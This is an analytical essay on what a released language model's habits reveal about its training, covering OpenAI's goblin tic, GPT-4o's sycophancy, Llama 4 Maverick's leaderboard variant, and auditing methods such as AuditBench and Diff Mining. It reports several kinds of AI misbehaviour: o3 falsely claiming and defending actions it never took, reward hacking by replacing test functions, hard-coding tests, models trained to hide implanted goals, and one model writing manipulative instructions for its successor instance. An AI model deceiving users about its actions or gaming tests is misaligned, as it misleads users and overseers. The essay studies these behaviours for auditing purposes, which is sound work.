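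Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in responses without that personality.

That ratio doesn't show that a reward was responsible. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality used a system prompt that described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. A model given such a prompt might mention goblins even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

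OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favoring creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favor creatures only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. It is harder to rule out that the reward favored playful answers in general and that goblins were more common in those, because OpenAI compared different answers to the same task, not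 two versions of one answer that differed only in the creature words. The Nerdy reward would have made goblins more frequent whether it favored the creature words themselves or playful answers in general.

The reward applied only to answers under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions also increased without that prompt, by nearly the same factor. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with a goblin had risen from 1% to 5%, the share of other answers with one might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05%. The formula for a fully trained model predicts no change where there is no reward. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding a word under one prompt can make it more probable under others.

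Later training can spread a habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward leads a model to mention goblins more often, some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the word even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

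OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in a prompt that the company had posted publicly on GitHub.

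| Evidence | Could outsiders get it? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions rise from one version to the next | Yes, by giving both versions the same questions | A change in training or in the system prompt |
| Mentions cluster under Nerdy | Yes, by testing each personality, though not the shares of traffic | An effect of the Nerdy prompt or of training under it |
| Codex prompt forbids creature talk | Yes, from public files | OpenAI regarded the habit as unwanted |
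| The Nerdy reward scores creature answers higher | No | The reward encouraged the habit |
| Mentions also rise in training without the Nerdy prompt | No | The habit spread from the rewarded setting |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contains creature words | No | GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit by imitation |

In March 2026, an outsider could have learned more from the clustering by giving a Nerdy-style prompt to other companies' models. If those models rarely mentioned goblins, training under that prompt would have been a better explanation than the prompt alone.

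GPT-5.5 would have been much harder to diagnose from outside because it had no Nerdy setting to compare with the others. An outsider might naturally have guessed that OpenAI rewarded whimsical language in all conversations, which doesn't match the company's account. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still part of GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning, but the examples in the model's fine-tuning data could have kept the habit going without it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also supplied some of the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so any examples the filter missed could have passed the habit to that model, even though OpenAI trained it after removing the reward.

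### When a habit spreads beyond its training prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced part of the goblin case in small open models. They fine-tuned each model on answers containing the word "Goblin" under a single system prompt, then measured how often it used the word under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt was a "playful mentor" prompt similar to Nerdy's, the model used the word mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others.

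The team repeated the experiment with 15 prompts, four habits and two models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default state. Habits tended to spread less when the prompt moved this activity further. The correlations averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

Taken alone, this result suggests that a habit rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed there. But earlier training changed how far habits spread. When the researchers trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then again under a specific one, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, partly because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. The same first round also made a different habit spread more widely. For models that later learned sycophancy (here, confirming users' wrong solutions), the gap fell from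 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI trains its models in many stages, which may help explain why the goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but a habit rewarded in reinforcement learning can spread too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B in the loophole setting described earlier, where the model can replace the function that runs the tests. The training prompt cast the model as a programmer. Afterward, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. Seeing a habit everywhere is therefore weak evidence that the developer rewarded it everywhere. A habit confined to one setting is better evidence of where training took place, unless the prompt alone produces the habit.

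A developer can also prevent this kind of spread. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behavior under its default prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, including the one used in training. The grader would still have accepted the cheat, but an outsider would rarely have seen the model use it.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

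OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It describes an update that combined a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to sycophancy. The company believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

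This could happen without a change in the main reward itself. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the user-feedback reward scores it 2 points above. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.7 points lower than the frank one's, but if they are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of flattery by about 0.0009 in the first case and 7.4 in the second.

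Outsiders had unusually good evidence that week because they could compare two versions of the same model released close together. They also had reason to suspect user ratings, since people who label preference data tend to favor answers that agree with them. But they couldn't tell from the comparison whether the update had added a reward for pleasing users or weakened a penalty for flattery, or whether some other change in the update was responsible. They also had little time to test, because OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the behavior. Anyone who started on Monday would have measured a patched model.

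OpenAI's tests before launch had missed the problem. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of these evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company's trials draw partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used, so a model trained to earn good ratings would probably do well in them.

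The explanation is less certain than the one for the goblins because OpenAI reported no comparison with a copy of the model trained without the user-feedback reward. Its account is therefore an informed judgment about several changes made at once, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena). Interconnects' *Llama 4* recounts that many people noticed the model behaved very differently there than it did elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Meta's announcement had said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version".

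LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons for public review. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta described the version as optimized for conversation. It also said, when asked, that it experiments with many variants, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

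LMArena's style control setting adjusts for features such as length and formatting, so it can be used to estimate how much presentation had helped. With the setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports. The version that Meta released came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions, although the adjustment may have missed some effects of style.

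Outsiders correctly inferred that Meta had tuned the leaderboard entry to win votes, but they couldn't tell how. Meta might have trained it with a reward model based on similar votes, fine-tuned it on chattier examples, or tried many variants and submitted the most popular one. Choosing among finished variants can favor long, heavily formatted answers even if no training reward favored them.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed to the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This doesn't show how those models were trained. Anyone who had studied the leaderboard conversations to learn how Meta trained the downloadable Maverick would have been studying the wrong model.

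### False claims by o3

Outsiders have also proposed explanations that no developer has fully confirmed. Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce tested it and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't take, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when users challenged them.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce suggested several causes of o3's false claims. A reward for correct final answers gives a model no incentive to admit that it can't solve a problem. Pretending to use a code tool may sometimes have helped o3 reach correct answers in training. OpenAI's reasoning models also can't see their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so o3 may invent an explanation when a user asks how it got an answer. This last cause comes from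 how OpenAI runs the model and could produce false claims under many different rewards.

Halstead and Westover found similar behavior in o3-mini and proposed another cause. They suspected deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its safety policies before answering. When they gave o3-mini requests it couldn't fulfill, its written reasoning often showed that it intended to deceive. Losing the reasoning from earlier turns can't explain a deception that a model plans within a single turn, but o3 and o3-mini may make false claims for different reasons.

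OpenAI trained o3 with both large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning and deliberative alignment, according to the model's system card. Both proposed causes were therefore present, so we can't tell from this which one was responsible.

OpenAI seems to have come closest to confirming Transluce's account in its August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, where it acknowledged that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because doing so can earn a high reward in training. This supports the general idea that rewards encouraged false claims, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an audit of o3's rewards like the one for goblins. In 2026, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* offered another explanation, that contradictory pressures in training had shaped o3, and labeled it speculation.

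### Habits learned from other models and from web text

A trace can also come from a reward that a developer used on a different model. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and R1 learned to write long reasoning before its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. These models also learned to reason at length, although DeepSeek did not train them with reinforcement learning.

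DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model solved 47.0% of problems from the AIME 2024 math competition, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. An outsider who assumed that the stronger reasoner was the one trained by reinforcement learning would have been wrong.

Distillation may also copy side effects of the original training. Fatemi and colleagues measured long wrong answers in a small distilled model. The model might have inherited these from R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, or they might only reflect harder questions. Either way, it would be a mistake to conclude that the small model itself was trained with GRPO.

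Long reasoning in these models is still evidence that someone rewarded correct answers, but the rewarded model was R1. The original model is easy to identify here because DeepSeek named it. When a developer doesn't name the original, classifiers that identify models from their writing may help, but they are less useful if outsiders have no access to it. For example, Meta trained Maverick using a larger model, Behemoth, which it hadn't released when Maverick came out, as Willison notes in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

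A model can even pick up another assistant's stock phrases without deliberate distillation. In December 2023, xAI's assistant Grok refused a request, saying it violated OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had accidentally included some of it in Grok's training data. An outsider could easily have guessed from the refusal that Grok had copied an OpenAI model, but couldn't have told whether xAI had done this on purpose. The refusal was also almost no evidence about xAI's own preference data.

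Training on fiction can have a similar effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories whose characters began to speak like pirates, or in Shakespearean English, after someone seeking help was rude to them. The assistant adopted the habits of the more helpful character more strongly, but when a system prompt made it sarcastic, it favored those of the less helpful one. The sarcasm result is tentative because only one model was trained for each setup. If it holds, a habit can appear mostly under one personality without any reward, which makes the outside clue in the goblin case weaker than it looked.

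Filtering out telltale words may not stop a model from inheriting a habit. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned them. The effect generally occurred only when both models had the same starting point. OpenAI's filter for creature words could therefore have missed part of a preference for goblins if the data came from a closely related model.

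### Which cases developers publish

Developers are more likely to publish an explanation when they have found one, and a single faulty reward is easier to find than a mixture of small causes. Suppose developers investigate 100 strange habits, 40 caused by a single reward and 60 by several causes combined. If they solve and publish 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the published sample will contain 32 single-reward cases and 6 with mixed causes. Single-reward cases will then make up 84% of the published sample but only 40% of the habits investigated. Anyone who used the published cases to set a prior would be far too confident that a habit came from one reward.

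The goblin case was also unusually easy to investigate. A computer can count the word "goblin", and an increase stands out because the word is rare. Long answers and caveats are common in ordinary writing, and several kinds of training produce them. OpenAI's success with goblins is therefore weak evidence of how often a similar audit would explain a model's wordiness.

Public attention affects the sample too. Users had noticed the goblins, GPT-4o's flattery and the difference between the two Mavericks before the companies explained them. OpenAI published its goblin report the same week its anti-goblin instruction became public. Companies may never explain a habit that annoys nobody, even if its cause would be easy to find.

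In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process that could reduce this bias. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The company intends to publish such reports soon after it observes a problem, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed it (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). One report concerned 27 cases in which an unreleased model, while summarizing its work on a long task, wrote manipulative instructions for the instance that would continue the task. Including unsolved cases like these would make the sample more representative, though OpenAI still decides which ones to report.

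Later that month, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The behavior resembles what Transluce had found in o3 more than a year earlier, but outsiders don't know whether the two models shared any reward.

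## Can systematic methods recover a training objective from a released model?

Researchers can test auditing methods on models they trained themselves, where they already know the right answer. Many of these methods recover something other than a reward. Some identify which model wrote a text, and others find a behavior, such as hard-coding test answers, without showing what kind of training produced it. The methods that come closest to recovering a reward need a reference model or the developer's own records.

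### Identifying a model from its text

Text alone is enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On another 1,000 answers per model, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The classifier didn't depend mainly on length or formatting. On four smaller open models, its accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary prompts, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when it asked for plain text. Shuffling the words in each answer hardly reduced accuracy, so word choice provided much of the signal.

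A model can have this kind of signature without being trained on rewards. Sun and colleagues also tested the base versions of the four open models, which had only been pretrained, and the classifier still identified the right one 87.3% of the time.

Pretraining data explains some of that, but Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found differences between models trained on identical data. They pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training text. A classifier identified the right model 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. When only the initial weights differed, accuracy was 39.9%. Two models can therefore differ consistently even when their developers made the same design choices.

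A source classifier also can't identify a cause, because its training labels are the names of models. Suppose a researcher collects text from ten models, five of them trained with a length-biased reward model, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier could succeed by learning to recognize each of the ten models. It would score almost perfectly on new text from those ten and no better than chance on an eleventh. To show that it had learned to detect the effects of the reward, the researcher would have to test it on models it had never seen, preferably from other developers, which requires many models with known rewards.

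Source classifiers are more useful for investigating distillation, because models trained on another model's output can inherit many of its idiosyncrasies, as Sun and colleagues found.

### Finding a hidden behavior through conversation

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated investigator could discover what researchers had trained a model to do. They implanted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russian interests and hard-coding test cases. They trained four models for each behavior, 56 in total.

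The versions differed in two training steps. To implant a behavior, the researchers used either example conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by fine-tuning on cleaned-up answers or with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also uses the confessions as examples of what to avoid. This second step was necessary because some models confessed readily. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

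The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its implanted behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. That tool had another model write many text openings, which the target model then continued without the usual chat format. In March 2026, the team had announced success rates of about 37% for conversation and over 50% for the best tools. They later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

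How the researchers had trained a model made a large difference to the investigator's success:

| How researchers trained the model | Average success across tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, then fine-tuning against confession | 51.3% |
| Conversations, then KTO against confession | 22.2% |

The text-continuation tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group, probably because those models had learned from documents and could be prompted to write similar ones. On the harder group, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

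It isn't clear which group better represents a released model. Rewards reinforce habits without giving the model documents that describe them, so the lower figure may be more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

Encouraging a model to be honest can make an audit worse. When one tool altered the model's internal activity to encourage honesty, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misbehavior they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

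AuditBench includes one of the three traces, test special-casing. Its models with the hard-coding behavior special-case tests for impossible problems and present the code as a complete solution. In some runs, the investigator used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features with readable labels. One label referred to input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the hard-coding.

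Even if it had succeeded, it would have found only a behavior, not a reward. The researchers had implanted special-casing with conversations and documents, rather than by running the model's code against tests and rewarding the model when the code passed. An outsider who found the behavior and inferred a unit-test reward would have been wrong about these models.

### Planting a signal before training

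An outsider who can influence a developer's training data can also plant a test in it. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a company is training on private documents it promised not to use. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives better ratings to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a short run of emoji. If the company trains on the documents together with the ratings, its model should become more likely to produce the pattern when the marker appears.

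The auditor then measures

s = average of log p(pattern | document with marker) − log p(pattern | same document without marker).

This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which only some companies provide. The researchers trained 100 small models on each of two datasets. Half of the models learned from the documents and half did not. When one model is picked at random from each half, the one that learned from the documents scores higher about 76% of the time, a figure called the AUROC, for which chance is 50%.

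On one dataset, the test flagged 67% of the models that had used the documents and 10% of those that had not. Given a 50% prior probability that a model used the documents, a positive result raises that probability to 87% (a likelihood ratio of 6.7), and a negative result lowers it to 27% (a ratio of 0.33 / 0.90, or about 0.37).

The experiment also measured how much of a reward model's preference reaches the final model. On the same dataset, the reward model scored the pattern 0.48 points higher when the marker was present. In the trained models, s was about 0.08, which makes the pattern about 8% more probable. Across the two datasets, Chen and colleagues estimate that 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference reached the trained model. The comparison is rough because one number is a reward score and the other is a difference in log-probability, but a reward model can still clearly favor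 a pattern that the trained model hardly shows.

An outside auditor could adapt this method to length by giving better ratings to long answers whenever a marker is present. A positive result would show that user ratings fed into the reward, but not whether the reward already favored length. The auditor would also need to plant many interactions. The experiments planted signals in 1% of the training data, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. In a dataset of 31,000 interactions, 1% is 310, all of which would have to pass the company's filtering.

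### Inferring a reward by comparing two models

With a reference model, outsiders can attempt inverse reinforcement learning. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover it by fitting a score

R(y) = w · h(y) + b,

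where h(y) is a list of numbers that represents the answer inside the original language model, and w contains the weights to be learned. They adjusted w so that non-toxic answers from the trained model scored above toxic answers from the original one. The recovered scores separated toxic from non-toxic test sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

The researchers knew that the reward concerned toxicity, and they chose answers and test sentences accordingly. An outsider would have to choose them without knowing what the developer rewarded.

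The recovered reward was also ambiguous. Eight versions performed about equally well, but some gave large penalties to toxic text while others gave large bonuses to harmless text. Training a new 70-million-parameter model with a recovered reward reduced the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training with the original reward reduced it to 6.7%. The recovered reward was therefore useful for training, but it may still differ from the original, because different rewards can produce the same behavior.

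Bou and colleagues address the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over w instead of a single answer. They assume that

P(trained model's answer scores higher) = σ(α · [R(y₊) − R(y₋)]),

where y₊ comes from the trained model, y₋ comes from the original model, and α sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in score. They start with a broad distribution centered on zero and update it with five batches of answer pairs. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, and its remaining width shows how uncertain the estimate is.

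That width was informative, because the method's uncertainty about the answers rose when the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. They also trained new models with the rewards estimated after each batch. The estimate from the first batch led to reward hacking, with repetitive, off-topic text that avoided toxic words. Estimates from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. An inferred reward can therefore fit the observed answers reasonably well and still encourage behavior that the original reward did not.

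The method worked less well on helpfulness, which is closer to what companies reward in chat assistants. The recovered reward scored the trained model's answer above the original's in about 73% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. Using an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 1-billion-parameter one hardly improved that figure. The procedure also used continuations of about 20 tokens, which are too short to show much of a preference about length.

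Both methods assume that a reward caused the differences between the two models. They will return a reward even if there was none, as in the earlier example of a model fine-tuned on recipes. For instance, if GRPO's division by length had made a model wordier, inverse reinforcement learning could return a reward for length that the developer never used.

### Finding what changed in a model's predictions

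Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for topics that became more prominent during fine-tuning, without assuming a reward. Their method needs the logits of both the fine-tuned model and its base model. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. For each token v after a piece of text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model.

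They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher logit even in a text about something else.

The researchers tried this on a copy of a model from an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the original model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly and trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it, and Kocher and colleagues note that some teams spent tens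 of hours on the task.

A single pass of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "decimal". The researchers found others by changing the comparison text. Spanish text, for example, produced color names, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word.

These words gave the topic of a belief but often not its content. The word "JavaScript" matched a belief that reward models penalize semicolons in JavaScript code, but an auditor who saw only that word wouldn't know that the belief was about semicolons, or whether reward models were believed to reward or penalize them. The researchers could match words to beliefs because they had the full list of beliefs.

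The game also involved beliefs about rewards that may never have been used. The fine-tuned model could believe that a reward model preferred chocolate even if none did. An auditor who recovered all 52 beliefs would know what the model had learned about reward models, but would have to investigate the model's own reward separately.

It is unclear how well Diff Mining would work on these three habits. Stock caveats might raise the logits of words such as "professional" and "consult", and hard-coding might raise those of words common in tests. A general preference for length has no characteristic word, although it might lower the logit of the token that ends an answer. The standard procedure could easily miss that change because it reads only the start of ordinary web texts.

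### Reading a training objective from the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, so researchers can also look for the training objective there. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters (small sets of changes to a model's weights) for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Most of the others came from DPO with reversed preferences, which taught the model to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers.

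Paul summarized each adapter by the size, shape and direction of its changes and trained classifiers on these summaries. The classifiers separated every pair of categories perfectly. The most relevant comparison was between adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences and those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences, because the two groups differed only in their preference data.

That comparison had only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten. A different analysis of the weight changes also separated the two groups, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But both groups used 200 training examples and the same random seed, so the adapters within a group seem to have differed mainly in how long training lasted. The classifier may have learned to recognize those particular examples, just as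 a text classifier can learn to recognize particular models. Testing it on adapters trained on new examples of the same kind of preference would help show whether it did.

The method failed when the weights were changed in a different way. Paul made ten adapters without training by calculating changes from the model's internal activity and writing them directly into the weights. A classifier trained to detect harmful changes from DPO rated all ten as healthier than every DPO adapter. These adapters also produced incoherent text, so they are a poor substitute for another realistic training method. Still, after this failure, there is little reason to trust a classifier trained on DPO models to assess a model trained with PPO or GRPO.

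Weights can nevertheless reveal training that a behavioral test misses. Adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters. Those trained to prefer unhelpful answers complied with 15.3%, a smaller increase than Paul had set in advance as meaningful, but the classifier still recognized them.

### Explaining a reward with the developer's records

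The most direct method requires versions of the model saved during training and the reward's scores for their answers. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, call their method Obj-Disco. It approximates the reward as a combination of a few objectives in plain language:

r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)).

Here each rᵢ scores an answer on one objective, such as conciseness, and C combines the scores, for example as a weighted sum.

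Obj-Disco builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the current list explains the reward poorly.
2. It shows a language model how answers to those prompts changed during training and asks for a description of the trend.
3. It keeps the proposed objective that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It checks that several AI judges score the objective consistently and that its average score follows a predictable trend over training.

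Suppose a reward model gives one answer 0.9 and another 0.5, and an objective called "accuracy" predicts 0.5 for both. This leaves 0.4 of the first answer's score unexplained. If answers with large unexplained scores are mostly long, the language model might propose "thoroughness" as the next objective. Adding it to the list would reduce the prediction error.

In experiments with popular open reward models, Obj-Disco captured more than 90% of the reward's behavior. It identified conciseness as one objective of a reward model used on summaries, so it can detect a preference about length. In a safety case study, it found that training encouraged the model to discuss illegal acts more freely, which other methods rarely detected.

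Obj-Disco can explain a reward that is already available for scoring answers, but an outsider with only the released model has no such scores. OpenAI had them for its goblin audit. The method would be useful to an outside inspector with legal or contractual access to the scores, or to a developer who wants to know what a complicated reward favors.

Even a good approximation may not distinguish between objectives that usually occur together, such as thoroughness and length, unless the developer also scores padded and shortened versions of the same answers.

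### What the methods recover

| Method | Access needed | What it can recover | Tests on length, test cheating or hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifiers | Text from known models | The model's identity | Length, but only to check that it didn't explain the results |
| AuditBench investigator | Conversation, with optional extra tools | An implanted behavior | Hard-coded test answers |
| Behavioral canaries | Planted feedback and token probabilities | Whether the developer used the planted data | None |
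| Inverse reinforcement learning | The model and its reference model | An estimated reward, if a reward caused the change | None; tested on toxicity and helpfulness |
| Diff Mining | Logits from the model and its base model | Topics of fine-tuning | None |
| Paul's weight classifier | Weights and examples of known training | Which known kind of training was used | None; harmlessness preferences are the closest |
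| Obj-Disco | Saved versions and reward scores | A description of the reward | Conciseness in summaries |

Only inverse reinforcement learning and Obj-Disco produce an estimate or description of a reward. None of these experiments tested whether a method could infer a length-biased reward model from verbosity, a unit-test reward from test special-casing, or refusal-heavy preference data from hedging.

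### A matched-pair experiment for the three traces

Researchers could measure the three inferences directly by training many models that differ in known design choices. They would start with the same reference model and vary the following:

- **Length.** One reward model learns from preference pairs in which longer answers win more often than their quality justifies. The other learns from balanced pairs. The researchers then score padded copies of the same answers to check that only one reward model favors length, since balanced data doesn't always remove the bias.
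- **Tests.** One model receives no reward for passing tests. Another is rewarded for passing tests it can see, and a third must also pass hidden tests. All three work on the same coding problems.
- **Refusals.** One preference dataset contains many pairs in which a refusal wins, and the other contains few. The datasets have the same size and include the same harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

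There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Training each with five random seeds and two reference models would produce 120 models. The seeds matter because, as Suzuki and colleagues found, two models can differ consistently even when their developers made all the same choices. Combining the choices would also reveal side effects, such as a test reward that makes ordinary answers longer.

Other researchers would then receive the models without information about their training. They would use the same questions and system prompts to measure unnecessary length, special-casing and stock caveats, then guess which choices produced each model. The measurements would provide the likelihood ratios that outsiders currently have to assume, and the guesses would show how well people use them.

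Suppose 45 of the 60 models with a length-biased reward wrote padded answers, compared with 15 of the 60 without one. The likelihood ratio would be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.9 to 4.8. The uncertainty would actually be greater, because models that share a reference model are likely to behave alike. Adding reference models would therefore reduce it more than adding the same number of seeds.

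The experiment should also include rival causes of response length. Some models trained with balanced reward models could learn from long demonstrations, and others could train with GRPO's division by length. Some models trained with length-biased rewards could also receive a length penalty. The final test should use a training algorithm and a reference model that the auditors have never practiced on, because Paul's classifier worked perfectly on familiar methods but failed on an unfamiliar one.

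Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Singhal and colleagues varied the length balance of preference data, the Qwen3-4B experiment varied a loophole in the tests, and Xue and colleagues varied the harmless examples that accompanied refusals. Among the auditing studies, Paul's comparison of two groups of DPO adapters comes closest. But none of these studies measured all three habits in the same models and then had outsiders guess the training choices.

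Even the full experiment would produce likelihood ratios that apply only to its own mix of models. If 50% of its models without a length-biased reward were trained on long demonstrations, compared with 90% of such models in the real world, the experiment would overstate how strongly long answers indicate a biased reward. Outsiders could correct for this only if developers disclosed how often they use each kind of training.
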